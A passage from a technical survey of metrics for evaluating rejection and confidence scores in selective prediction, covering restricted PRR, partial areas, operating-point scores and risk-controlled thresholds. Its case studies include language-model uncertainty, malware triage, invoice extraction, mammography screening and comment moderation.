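In published results, the limit probably matters most among the leading methods, whose scores are close. On question answering with Mistral 7B, three methods in the LM-Polygraph benchmark share the top average PRR of 0.48, and two more have 0.47 and 0.46. When Goloburda and colleagues combine all their question types, the two best methods score 0.426 and 0.425. A small change in the limit could reorder such methods. It is unlikely to make a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true competitive,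 because that method has an average PRR of −0.03 with Mistral 7B.

PRR values from papers with different limits are not comparable either. In the ten-prediction example, the same ranking gets a PRR of 0.29 or 0.54 depending on the limit.

### What a shared limit makes fair

With a shared limit, all models are compared over the same rejection rates, which solves the problem E-AUoptRC has with models of different accuracy. The PRR still leaves accuracy out of the comparison, so plain risk over the shared range is better for choosing a model.

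These papers mostly compare uncertainty scores for the same model's outputs. If each output is either right or wrong, all the scores share one accuracy and therefore one optimal point, and ending the area there would compare them as fairly as a fixed rejection rate does. A fixed rate matters more when researchers average over datasets, because the optimal point changes with accuracy, and a model may get 38% of maths problems right and 64% of multiple-choice questions.

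Even then, the limit gives each dataset the same rejection rate rather than the same threshold, because the benchmark ranks each dataset separately, cuts each at 50% and averages the results. A chatbot with a single threshold might reject 80% of maths answers and 20% of trivia answers. Ye and colleagues raise this problem for the failure AUROC. They point out that setting a different threshold for each kind of request would generally be impractical, so they also test mixtures of tasks. Averaged over eight models, the mean uncertainty per token (a word or part of a word) has a failure AUROC between 0.72 and 0.76 on four separate kinds of function call, but 0.71 when they combine all four. Summing the uncertainty over the tokens instead gives 0.71 to 0.77 separately and 0.76 combined. Averaging the separate results would mostly hide this difference, because the two scores are close on the separate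 tasks.

Piatrashyn and colleagues' system, ReDAct, provides a small test of whether the restricted PRR predicts practical success. ReDAct carries out tasks in simulated environments. A small language model proposes each action, and if its uncertainty is too high, a larger model decides instead. The test compared three uncertainty measures, all computed from the probabilities of the action's tokens, on 2,411 actions in simulated household tasks, 856 of which a judging model marked as wrong. The PRR up to 50% rejection was 0.424 for average token entropy, 0.417 for sequence probability and 0.399 for perplexity. Although perplexity had the lowest PRR of the three, it gave the best results when they ran the complete system.

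This is weak evidence against the PRR, since the three values are close and a bad action can spoil everything that follows it. But the system handed over only about 15% of its decisions, so it did not use most of the rejection rates in the range from 0 to 50%.

### The partial area under the ROC curve

Medical statisticians faced a similar choice long before researchers applied the PRR to language models. A ROC curve shows the share of ill people a test detects (the true-positive rate) against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate). The full area includes thresholds at which the test flags half of all healthy people, which no screening programme could afford. The partial area stops at an acceptable false-positive rate f₀:

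partial area = integral of the true-positive rate over false-positive rates from 0 to f₀

A perfect test has a partial area of f₀ and a useless one f₀²/2. The usual rescaling makes these values 1 and 0.5:

standardized partial area = ½ × [1 + (partial area − f₀²/2) / (f₀ − f₀²/2)]

For f₀ = 0.1 and a partial area of 0.05, the standardized value is 0.74.

This number looks like an ordinary AUROC but can't be interpreted as one. An AUROC of 0.74 means that a random ill person scores higher than a random healthy person 74% of the time. The partial area divided by f₀ has a similar interpretation, except that the healthy person is drawn from the highest-scoring tenth of healthy people. In the example it is 0.5, so the ill person scores higher half the time.

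When two curves cross, which test has the larger partial area also depends on f₀. A researcher who chooses the range after seeing the curves can therefore choose one that favours a particular test, so the range should be based on the programme's needs and fixed in advance. The partial area can also be statistically inefficient. With 1,000 healthy participants and f₀ = 0.1, the order of the 900 with the lowest scores has no effect on it. If one test is better across the whole curve, a study may need more participants to show the difference with the partial area than with the full area.

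The first two problems apply directly to the restricted PRR. Its value can't easily be interpreted as a probability, and the ten-prediction example shows how the winner can depend on the range. The limit removes the low-coverage region, where the risk estimates are noisiest, so the loss of efficiency may be smaller.

The two restrictions do not select the same thresholds. If the task is to detect a classifier's errors, the true-positive rate is the share of errors that the system rejects and the false-positive rate is the share of correct predictions that it rejects. Then

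rejection rate = (1 − a) × true-positive rate + a × false-positive rate

At 80% accuracy and 50% rejection, a perfect score rejects 37.5% of the correct predictions, while a random one rejects 50%. Fixing the rejection rate limits how many cases go to reviewers, while fixing the false-positive rate limits how many correct predictions the system rejects. The rejection rate is the more natural limit for a team with a fixed number of reviewers.

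### A partial AUGRC for a known range

Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications in which some coverages are known to be irrelevant. It is the area under the generalized risk, the share of all inputs that are accepted errors, between two chosen coverages c₀ and c₁. An error at position t then has the weight

c₁ − max(t, c₀) for t < c₁, and 0 otherwise

When the area covers only the range from 0.5 to 1, an error in the more confident half has a weight of 0.5 and an error at t = 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, a ratio of 5. For an AURC limited to the same range, the ratio is 7. These ratios are close, so the choice between the two areas matters much less than it does over the whole curve.

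The partial AUGRC can still depend on the rejection limit. In the ten-prediction example with a 50% limit, it is 0.10 for errors at ranks 3, 8 and 10, and 0.12 for errors at ranks 6, 7 and 8. With a 75% limit, both are 0.12. Changing the limit produces a tie here, whereas it reverses the order under the PRR.

The range can also end below full coverage. A laboratory that always sends between 10% and 20% of its slides to a specialist would score only coverages from 0.8 to 0.9. Over that range, the ranking with errors at 3, 8 and 10 lets through two errors in ten slides, and the other ranking lets through three. Dividing the partial AUGRC by the width of the range gives these averages, 20% and 30% of all slides, which a laboratory manager can understand without knowing about areas or perfect rankings.

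## Metrics at a single operating point

The narrowest possible range of coverages is a single operating point. For example, a laboratory that always sends 15% of its slides to a specialist can measure the classifier's error rate on the accepted 85%. That error rate applies only to that operating point, and the estimate may be based on only a few errors.

### Three scores for one point

Franc and colleagues describe three ways of choosing an operating point, and each has its own score.

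| Score | What the user learns | What the user must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at fixed coverage | How often accepted predictions are wrong when people review a set share of cases | The coverage |
| Coverage at target risk | How many cases the system can handle at a tolerable error rate | The highest tolerable risk |
| Expected cost | What errors and rejections cost together | A price for an error and a price for a rejection |

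Many papers report accuracy at a fixed coverage, which is one minus the risk at that coverage. The Trust Index is a similar score, but the classifier's accuracy, rather than the user, determines the coverage.

The cost version is the oldest, dating to Chow's work in 1970. Franc and colleagues trace the target-risk version to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek, and they knew of no formal definition of the fixed-coverage version before their own.

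Risk at fixed coverage and coverage at target risk are both read from the risk-coverage curve, the first at a chosen coverage and the second at a chosen risk. If one model's curve lies below another's at every coverage, that model does better on all three scores. If the curves cross, the scores can rank the models differently.

Coverage at target risk can also jump when the target changes slightly. In the ten-prediction example with errors at ranks 3, 8 and 10, a user who tolerates a risk of 15% can accept seven predictions, because one error in seven is 14.3%, but a user who tolerates 14% can accept only two. The high-confidence error at rank 3 causes this jump, because the system then has to accept several correct predictions to bring the risk back down.

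### The price of an error and the price of a rejection

Suppose an error costs C_e, a rejection costs C_r, and an accepted correct prediction costs nothing. If a prediction is wrong with probability p, accepting it costs p × C_e on average and rejecting it costs C_r. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

p < C_r / C_e

If an error costs as much as 20 specialist reviews, the system should accept only predictions that are less than 5% likely to be wrong. If a review costs more than an error, the system should accept every prediction.

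At coverage c, the average cost per case is

cost = C_e × c × (selective risk) + C_r × (1 − c)

Two systems with the same coverage reject the same share of inputs, so the one with the lower risk has the lower total loss, however errors and rejections are weighted. The weights matter when the systems run at different coverages, or when someone has to choose the coverage.

The rule needs a real probability of error, so calibration matters here, although it doesn't for ranking. The image classifier in *ShiftGuard* had an average confidence of 98.1% on a set of images but classified only 92.4% of them correctly. Applying the 5% limit directly to its softmax probabilities would probably mean accepting too many predictions. Trying several thresholds on labelled data and keeping the one with the lowest loss is safer, and requires only a good ranking.

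The hardest part is often deciding how much weight to give errors relative to rejections. Franc and colleagues point out that the two may have different physical units, as with a missed tumour and ten minutes of a radiologist's time.

Setting the penalty for abstaining to zero also causes a problem. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, study systems that check scientific claims against published evidence. They assume that wrongly supporting a claim carries a larger penalty than wrongly refuting one, and that abstaining carries none. Under the cost rule, the system should then abstain whenever there is any chance of error, which in practice is always. They avoid this result by minimising selective risk at a controlled coverage.

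Abdaljalil and colleagues use one confidence threshold for both verdicts, but because they treat one kind of error as worse than the other, they would need two thresholds if abstaining also carried a penalty. For example, if a false "supports" is as bad as ten reviews and a false "refutes" is as bad as five, the system should accept "supports" when the chance of error is below 10% and "refutes" when it is below 20%. They account for the difference in the rules that turn evidence into a verdict, but their evaluation counts every error equally, so it can't show whether those rules reduce the worse kind.

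### The same comparison at four coverages

*ShiftGuard* shows how much a verdict on failure detection can depend on the operating point. Its classifier, a ResNet-18, has 92.92% accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so it makes 708 errors. One confidence score is the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one class. Another uses logistic regression to combine the entropy, the highest softmax probability, and the distance between the image's internal features and the average features of the predicted class. Both scores rank the same predictions.

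| Coverage | Errors accepted with entropy | Errors accepted with three signals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 34 |
| 70% | 43 | 111 |
| 80% | 98 | 171 |
| 90% | 281 | 286 |
| 100% | 708 | 708 |

At 50% coverage, the three-signal score accepts more than four times as many errors as entropy alone. At 90%, the two accept nearly the same number. The optimal point is at 92.92%, where interpolating between the published counts gives about 380 accepted errors and a Trust Index of about 0.96 for either score. An evaluation that started at the optimal point would therefore show no harm from adding the distance signal, although the AURC is 58% higher with three signals than with entropy alone.

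*ShiftGuard* offers a possible explanation but does not test it. The classifier's confident predictions have almost identical softmax probabilities, so even a little noise from the distance signal can reorder them. The uncertain predictions have probabilities that are further apart, so the same noise reorders them less.

Given prices, these counts can be used to choose a coverage. The next table gives the lowest total cost for the 10,000 images among the five coverages above, with the cost of one review as the unit.

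| Price of one error | Cheapest coverage | Cost with entropy | Cost with three signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reviews | 90% | 2,405 | 2,430 |
| 20 reviews | 70% | 3,860 | 5,220 |
| 100 reviews | 50% | 5,800 | 8,400 |

The choice of score changes the cost by 1% when errors cost little, but the three-signal score costs 45% more when one error costs as much as 100 reviews.

The cost rule determines which coverage is cheapest. With entropy, raising coverage from 80% to 90% adds 1,000 images, of which the classifier gets 183 (18.3%) wrong. If an error costs as much as five reviews, the limit is 20%, so accepting these images saves money, though only just. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the limit drops to 5%. The error rate is 1.8% for images between 50% and 70% coverage, but 5.5% for those between 70% and 80%, which is above the limit, so the system should stop at about 70%.

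A "5% limit" can therefore apply to each prediction's chance of error, which leads to a coverage of about 70%, or to the average risk, which allows at least 94%. At 94% coverage, the measured risk with entropy is 4.45%. A target for the average risk always allows the system to accept some predictions that are riskier than the target, because the surest predictions bring the average down. When coverage rises from 90% to 94%, the system accepts 397 more images and misclassifies 35% of them. A user who sets a target risk of 5% may not realise that the accepted predictions include these.

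### How many errors a figure rests on

If the system accepts m predictions and a share r of them is wrong, the measured risk has

standard error = √(r(1 − r)/m)

For 8 errors in 5,000, the risk is 0.16% and the standard error is 0.057 percentage points. With so few errors, two standard errors on either side of the estimate is a poor interval. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% interval from 0.07% to 0.32%, so the true risk could be less than half the measured risk or almost twice as high. For the three-signal score, with 34 errors, the interval is 0.47% to 0.95%.

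When errors are rare, the standard error divided by the risk is roughly one over the square root of the number of accepted errors, which is 35% for 8 errors and 6% for 281. Relative uncertainty is therefore higher at low coverage, both because the system accepts fewer predictions and because a good confidence score leaves few errors among them. A test set large enough to measure the risk well at 90% coverage may be far too small at 50%.

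Separate intervals are a crude way to compare two scores for the same predictions, because the scores accept many of the same errors. A sign test counts only the errors that one score accepts and the other rejects. *ShiftGuard* doesn't report how many errors the two scores share, but at two of the coverages the conclusion is the same however many they share. At 50% coverage, even if they shared none, the split would be 8 errors against 34, which would happen less than once in 10,000 times if the scores were equally good. At 90%, the most one-sided split possible is five errors against none, which would happen about 6% of the time, so the test images can't show a difference at that coverage.

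These calculations account only for chance variation in which images were in the test set. The study trained a single network, so another training run could give different counts.

### Whether an area is more stable

*ShiftGuard* also compares failure AUROC using 2,000 bootstrap samples of the test images. Adding the distance signal to a combination of the other two signals lowers failure AUROC by 0.042 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.049), or nearly 12 standard errors. The difference in accepted errors is at most about 8.5 standard errors at any of the four coverages, even with the most favourable overlap, and is between four and five at 50% coverage.

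The area gives the clearer result because it uses all 708 errors, while the comparison at 50% coverage depends on at most 42. The AURC also benefits from using all the errors. A rough calculation from the published counts gives the AURC with entropy a standard error of 5% to 8% of its value, depending on where the eight most confident errors lie. That is about as precise as the risk at 90% coverage and far more precise than the risk at 50%. A single error at the very top of the ranking would make the AURC noticeably less stable.

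However, the more precise number measures something different. Someone who will run the system at 50% coverage needs to know the risk there, which can't be inferred from errors at 90% coverage without assuming something about the shape of the curve. If the interval at 50% is too wide, that user needs more labelled data.

### Why a threshold can miss its target

The counts above fix the coverage on the test images themselves. A deployed system needs a threshold set beforehand on other data, and that threshold then determines its coverage and risk.

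A coverage target is easier to hit than a risk target because it requires no labels. With 1,000 past cases, a threshold that accepts 85% of them should accept 85% of new cases from the same source, give or take about one percentage point. If the threshold accepts 850 labelled cases and 5% of them are wrong, the standard error of the estimated risk is 0.75 percentage points, and the true risk is about as likely to be above 5% as below it.

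Searching for the best threshold makes this worse. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest coverage at a measured risk below 5% will tend to pick one whose measured risk is low partly by chance. *When should we trust the annotation?* rejects simple matching on held-out data because it doesn't account for the variability of a finite sample.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed risk

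Risk control replaces the measured risk with a cautious upper bound. *ShiftGuard* fixes a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels. For each threshold, it counts the accepted predictions and errors among up to 1,000 labelled calibration images and calculates the highest true risk reasonably compatible with those counts. It then chooses the threshold that accepts the most images among those whose bound is below the target.

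The bound has to account for the search over 315 candidate rules, which combine five confidence scores, 21 thresholds for each score and three sizes of calibration set. To be 95% sure that all 315 bounds hold at once, *ShiftGuard* limits each bound's failure probability to 0.05/315, or about 0.016%.

With entropy and a 5% target, the chosen threshold accepts 846 of the 1,000 calibration images, of which 15 are wrong. The observed risk is 1.8%, and the upper bound is 4.03%. A single rule fixed in advance would have given a bound of about 2.7%, so much of the gap between the observed risk and the bound comes from the allowance for the search. On the test images, the threshold accepts 84.82%, with an observed risk of 2.05%. The three-signal score accepts 80.61%, with an observed risk of 2.21%.

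The guarantee reduces coverage considerably. An entropy threshold could have accepted 94% of the test images and still stayed below 5%, so the certified threshold sends about nine more images in every hundred to review than the target required. Part of this gap comes from the coarse list of thresholds, which are about five percentage points of coverage apart. A finer list would need more candidates, and so a larger allowance for the search.

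Small calibration sets reduce certified coverage further. With 250 calibration images, entropy's certified coverage on the test images falls to 70.84%, and no threshold for the three-signal score qualifies. Under the allowance for 315 rules, a threshold that makes no calibration errors can qualify for a 5% target only if it accepts at least 171 images. At 70% coverage the three-signal score has a risk of 1.6%, so nearly three errors would be expected among the 175 images it would accept from a set of 250.

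At 70% coverage, both scores have a test risk far below 5%, so a user with unlimited labels could use either. With 250 labels, only one of them comes with a guarantee. Certified coverage therefore depends on both the confidence score and the calibration set, so it is not directly comparable between papers whose calibration sets differ in size.

*When should we trust the annotation?* uses a related method, introduced by Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017, to identify molecules from mass spectra. It calibrates on half of its 17,556 test spectra, measures coverage on the other half, and allows only a 0.1% chance that the true risk exceeds the target. The best model in its main experiments ranks the right molecule first for only 13% of spectra. At a target risk of 5%, that model could therefore accept no more than about 14% of spectra (0.13/0.95), even with a perfect confidence ranking.

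In all these methods, the guarantee applies to the average risk over future cases from the same source, not to each image or patient, and it can fail if the incoming cases change. *ShiftGuard* tests only clean images, so it has no results on distribution shift.

### Thresholds when the data change

The Android malware study by Herzog and colleagues measures how such a change affects a threshold. At the start of each month, they set the threshold that would have referred an average of 400 apps a month over the preceding six months. They use only the confidence scores to set it, because in practice most labels are not available in time. They then keep the threshold fixed for the month and count how many new apps are referred.

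The quota is to refer 11.7% of arriving apps to analysts, but the actual rate ranges from 8.9% to 23.6% across the 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score. Thirteen combinations refer fewer apps than planned, and for twelve of those the shortfall grows over time. CADE with softmax confidence has the highest rate, about twice the quota. CADE with its own distance score refers 12.7%, so the difference is due to the choice of score alone.

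For these results, the researchers reset the threshold every month. They also tried a fixed threshold, which stayed further from the quota.

A fixed risk would probably be even harder to maintain than a fixed workload. Herzog and colleagues don't test a risk target, but both things that determine the risk get worse over their 30 months. Detection F1 falls by 0.8 to 1.6 points per month for every combination. The failure AUROC also declines for 13 of the 16 combinations, and for DRMD, the best detector, it falls from 0.74 in the first six months to 0.62 in the last six. A threshold that kept the risk below a target at the start could easily let it rise above the target by the end, and noticing this would require fresh labels.

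On three older malware datasets, where the researchers tested five of the methods, F1 mostly held steady or rose instead of declining. But a classifier's confidence can get worse at ranking its failures even as F1 improves, and monitoring only detection performance would miss this. On one of those datasets, AndroZoo, with 50 new labels a month, the F1 of a neural network called DeepDrebin rose by 1.8 points per month while its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

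The standard error of an operating-point score from a single test set therefore leaves out two sources of uncertainty. The threshold may give a different coverage on new cases, and the risk at that coverage may have changed. Repeating the measurement every month, as in the malware study, shows both changes.

### Comparing methods and choosing a setting

Traub and colleagues argue, by analogy with ordinary classification, that a single operating point can mislead about a confidence score's overall quality. For example, a researcher who reported only the *ShiftGuard* counts at 90% coverage would conclude that the two scores are equally good, although one lets through four times as many errors as the other at 50%.

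As with a partial area, researchers should choose the coverage before they see the curves, but the choice may still be arbitrary if nobody knows where the method will run.

Metrics at a single operating point are more useful to someone about to deploy a system. At 90% coverage, the 58% difference in AURC has no practical consequence, and a hospital cannot tell from an AURC of 0.0086 how many accepted results will be wrong. Traub and colleagues accept this argument for applied use, where a limit on risk or coverage already determines the threshold.

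A short table of accepted errors at several coverages is a good compromise between a single operating point and the AURC. From the five rows above, a reader can calculate the total penalty for any weighting of errors and rejections and put an interval on each risk, which is impossible from the AURC alone. Ranking dozens of methods still requires an area alongside the table, because curves that cross at different places have no obvious order.

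Several studies report both kinds of metric. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) compare measures of a language model's uncertainty about its answer to a question. Their proposed measure uses only the probability of the answer the model produces by always choosing the most likely next token. Averaged over six models and several question-answering tasks, it has a failure AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best method that samples ten answers. They also report accuracy on the 80% of answers with the lowest uncertainty, and describe their measure as highly competitive there.

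The extra figure is easier to interpret, but it is less precise on the smallest dataset, which has a little over 300 maths problems. About 240 of those remain at 80% coverage, and if 80% of the answers to them are right, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. Comparing methods on the same answers reduces the uncertainty, but small differences at 80% coverage are still weak evidence that one method is better.

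*When should we trust the annotation?* reports coverage at several target risks and a relative AURC, which is one minus the unrestricted PRR. The relative AURC is used to compare confidence scores, while coverage measures how many identifications a chemist can get from a given score.

The two kinds of metric differ most sharply in the malware study. Herzog and colleagues ranked the predictions of one classifier, HCC, with two different confidence scores. Softmax confidence has a better E-AURC than HCC's own score (0.054 against 0.071) and places more of each month's errors among the 400 least certain apps (27% against 17%). But at the monthly threshold, the F1 score on the accepted apps is 25.8% with softmax confidence and 43.2% with HCC's own score, compared with 39.1% without rejection.

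Threshold transfer explains little of this. When the researchers instead removed exactly the planned number of apps each month, F1 on the accepted apps fell by 1.8 points on average, and the 16 combinations stayed in almost the same order. The main reason is that F1 counts correctly detected malware but not correctly cleared harmless apps. Softmax confidence tends to be low for apps that the classifier flags as malware, so rejecting uncertain apps removes many correct detections from the accepted set.

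Whether that is a failure depends on what happens to the rejected apps. If analysts confirm the malware among them, the lower F1 on accepted apps exaggerates the harm. Herzog and colleagues note that this F1 does not measure detection after analyst review. To choose between the two HCC scores, an operator would have to count the malware that gets past both the classifier and the analysts, and the hours the analysts spend.

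## Where deployed systems set their rejection rate

Ao and colleagues defend their cut partly by claiming that users are unlikely to discard more than half of their data. Most published rejection rates are consistent with this claim, but few come from live use, and a system that accepts more than half of its cases can still run far below its optimal point.

### Invoices at Basware

The Finnish software company Basware extracts details such as the invoice number, date and total from PDF invoices. Six image models each predict where a field is on the page. The system processes an invoice automatically only if its confidence in five important fields is high enough, and people inspect the other invoices. Inspection reduces profits, so one of Basware's key performance indicators is the share of invoices it automates at an acceptable precision.

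In *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen (2023) trained a second model to predict from the six models' outputs whether all five fields were right. They tested it on about 24,000 invoices. At the precision Basware requires in production, coverage was 65.6% with the older confidence score and 73.2% with the second model's score. The share of invoices needing inspection therefore fell by more than a fifth, from 34.4% to 26.8%.

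Both figures come from an offline test on single-page invoices whose layouts the system recognised. Production decisions at the time depended mainly on how many of the six models agreed, so Basware's real automation rate may have differed from 65.6%.

Kivimäki and colleagues give neither the required precision nor the system's accuracy on all invoices, but their other results put bounds on that accuracy. With the new score, the failure AUROC is 0.911 and the accuracy averaged over all coverages is 0.842. If the system got more than about 71% of invoices right, this average would be higher than 0.842 even with the least favourable placement of errors that fits the AUROC. If it got less than about 54% right, the average would be lower even with the most favourable placement. The optimal point is therefore at a coverage between about 54% and 71%, and Basware's coverage of 73.2% is above that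 range.

At that coverage, at least 3% of the automated invoices must contain an error if the accuracy is 71%, and at least 18% if it is 60%. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the reference data, which people entered by hand.

### Live breast screening

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites that used software from the German company Vara. The software tags the least suspicious exams as normal. Its safety net warns a radiologist who has just judged a highly suspicious exam to be normal.

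The thresholds were set using older German screening data to tag 60% of exams as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. They transferred well to actual use, where the software tagged 56.7% as normal and triggered the safety net for 1.5%. By contrast, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system needed new thresholds at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service because of a shift in the data.

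Radiologists in PRAIM still read the exams tagged as normal, but faster, with a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for exams without a tag or warning. The software tagged 56.7% of exams as normal in live use but decided no exam without a radiologist.

Radiologists read every exam, so we can count the cancers they found that the tags would have missed. There were 45 among the 262,055 tagged exams, or 1.7 per 10,000, which is 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers that screening found. The true number is probably higher, since a cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed would appear only at follow-up.

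The tags may also have influenced the radiologists. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged exams when at least one of them used the AI-supported viewer, and 2.3 when neither did. This evidence is weak because radiologists chose which viewer to use for each exam, and the difference is only about two standard errors.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study. The recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, would have been 15% lower than with ordinary double reading. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose exams were tagged normal, and only 20 of them had cancer.

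A trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to automation. Each of 31,301 women's exams went through both standard double reading and a strategy in which radiologists skipped the exams that the software classed as low risk. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, from the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, describes this design. Under the second strategy, radiologists skipped about two-thirds of the exams, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

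Workload was 63.6% lower with the AI strategy, according to the trial's abstract, republished by the Institut national du cancer (2026). Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the recall rate also increased by 14.8%. Here too, radiologists read every exam, because the standard arm included all the women.

The trial also gives a rough check on simulations. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* reports an earlier simulation with exams from Córdoba, all of them tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces images in slices. The simulation predicted 72.4% less work and 16.7% fewer recalls. For tomosynthesis exams in the trial, the workload fell by 65.5% and the recall rate was stable. The two strategies differed in some details, but a simulated rejection rate is only an estimate of the rate in practice.

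### Simulated breast screening

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier version of the Vara software on past exams. When it decided every case alone, the software had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3% at two screening sites that had supplied no training data. The average radiologist did better on both, with 87.2% and 93.4%.

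The software then decided only the exams it was confident about, using one threshold for normal exams and another for suspicious ones, and the radiologists' original decisions stood for the rest. In the main configuration, the software correctly cleared 63.0% of exams. The combined system had a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.3%, better than the radiologists alone. The software was therefore worse than a radiologist when it decided every exam, and useful only when it left about a third of them to the radiologists.

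The researchers chose this configuration because it gave the largest gain in sensitivity on their validation data without lowering specificity. They also published results for other thresholds:

| Share of cancers below the "normal" threshold in the validation data | Share of exams correctly cleared at the two new sites |
|---|---|
| 5% | 73.8% |
| 3% (main configuration) | 63.0% |
| 2% | 53.1% |
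| 1% | 44.5% |

The system clears more than half of the exams when the limit on missed cancers is 2%, but fewer than half when it is 1%. For this software, the claim that users won't reject most of their data therefore depends on how many missed cancers a screening programme tolerates. The simulation included only cancers that screening had found, so its results don't cover cancers that both readers missed.

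Dembrower, Wåhlin and Liu (2020), in *Effect of artificial intelligence-based triaging of breast cancer screening mammograms*, simulated a system in which no radiologist reads the lowest-scoring exams. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* reports that radiologists could have skipped more than 60% of the exams without missing a cancer. According to the review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, the sample included 547 women with cancer, and the software missed none of the cancers that radiologists would have detected. Even if radiologists had detected all 547, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 0.5%.

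Other simulations cleared far fewer exams. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, one system could cut the reading workload by 17% while wrongly clearing 1% of the cancers, or by 47% while wrongly clearing 7%. *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms* tested a model that only clears exams as cancer free. Radiology Business reports that radiologists still read 80.7% of the mammograms, so the model's coverage was 19.3%. Sensitivity was 90.1%, compared with 90.6% when radiologists read everything.

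The review *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* cites a range of 17% to 91% for the share of normal mammograms that triage systems correctly identify. That range is too wide to establish a typical rejection rate for breast screening.

### When the system can accept only one class

The standard risk-coverage curve assumes that the system may accept a confident prediction of any class, but many screening systems are allowed to accept only "normal" predictions. If the software predicts cancer, the exam goes to a radiologist and counts as rejected, however confident the prediction.

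For such a system, the exams have to be sorted from least to most suspicious. Coverage is the share of exams tagged as normal, and the only possible error is to tag an exam with cancer as normal. At full coverage the system tags every exam as normal, so the selective risk equals the share of women with cancer. In PRAIM this was 0.62%, and would have been the same with any other software.

A perfect score would tag every exam without cancer and no others, so the optimal point for the PRAIM tags is a coverage of 99.4%. The band that Ao and colleagues recommend would then include only settings where radiologists read at most six exams in a thousand. The Trust Index would be equally uninformative, because tagging exams at random would give about 0.994.

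At the actual coverage, the selective risk is 0.017%, which looks negligible next to any figure from the image benchmarks. The share of cancers that the system would miss is easier to judge:

share of cancers missed = (coverage × selective risk) / (share of women with cancer)

For PRAIM, the share of cancers missed is (0.567 × 0.017%)/0.62%, or about 1.6%. Clearing the same share of exams at random would miss 56.7%. Plotting missed cancers against cleared exams would therefore describe the system better than the standard curve does.

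Systems that clear low-scoring exams and also recall high-scoring ones fit the standard curve better, but they have another problem. *An artificial intelligence-based mammography screening protocol* simulates a system that clears exams scoring below 5 out of 10 and recalls women whose score exceeds a higher threshold. Radiologists read the rest. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports a 62.6% workload reduction for a simulation with this design.

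Selective risk counts a false alarm and a missed cancer equally, and false alarms are far more common. In the main configuration that Leibig and colleagues tested, the validation thresholds allow 3% of cancers to pass as normal and 2% of normal exams to trigger a warning. At PRAIM's cancer rate, there would be about a hundred false alarms for every missed cancer. The selective risk would be about 3%, nearly all of it from false alarms, the less serious error.

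### Comment moderation with few reviewers

Online platforms often receive far more comments than moderators can read. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) simulated moderators who review 0.1% to 20% of comments and always decide correctly. The model decides the rest, so its coverage is 80% to 99.9%. The researchers chose these limits for their tests and didn't tie them to any particular platform's staffing.

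Ten versions of a toxicity classifier were trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and tested on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from news sites. Their accuracy ranged from 92.3% to 94.8% on Wikipedia and from 96.3% to 98.0% on the news sites.

Coverage is high throughout, but many settings are still below the optimal point. The least accurate version on Wikipedia misclassifies 7.7% of comments. Three of the study's eight review limits (10%, 15% and 20%) exceed that error rate, so an evaluation cut off at the optimal point would exclude them. For a version with 98% accuracy on the news sites, it would also exclude the 5% limit.

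High accuracy here mostly reflects how rare toxic comments are. They make up about 2.5% of the news-site data, so a model that approved every comment would be right about 97.5% of the time. The five versions trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss reach at most 96.7%. An optimal point based on accuracy would therefore be higher for the model that detects no toxic comments.

Kivlichan and colleagues measure the accuracy of the combined system, counting every reviewed comment as correct:

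combined accuracy = model accuracy + (share reviewed) × (share of reviewed comments that the model got wrong)

This is one minus the generalized risk that Traub and colleagues use, since the only remaining errors are those the system accepted. It also shows how quickly extra reviews stop helping. A model that is wrong on 3.7% of comments can gain at most 3.7 percentage points from review. If moderators review 20% of comments, at least four in five of their reviews confirm a decision that was already right.

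The study also compares two ways of choosing comments for moderators to review. The usual reject option sends them the comments the model is least certain about. The other method, which the researchers describe as common, sends those with the highest toxicity scores, so the model decides mainly the comments that look harmless. The uncertainty method gave the combined system a better AUROC throughout. But the toxicity method found more model errors per review once moderators reviewed a large enough share of comments, and that share was lower on the news-site data than on Wikipedia.

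A platform that requires a person to approve every removal would still have to send reviewers the comments that look toxic. Its reject option would then apply to only one class, as in breast screening.

### A language model that defers to a larger one

In benchmark tests, ReDAct, the system by Piatrashyn and colleagues, deferred about 15% of cases to a larger, more expensive language model rather than to a person. The researchers set the threshold by fixing the average number of calls to the larger model per task, so cost determines the coverage.

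The judging model marked 64.5% of the small model's actions in the household tasks as correct, so the optimal coverage is well below the operating coverage of about 85%. Even if every deferred action were wrong, about 24% of the accepted actions would still be wrong.

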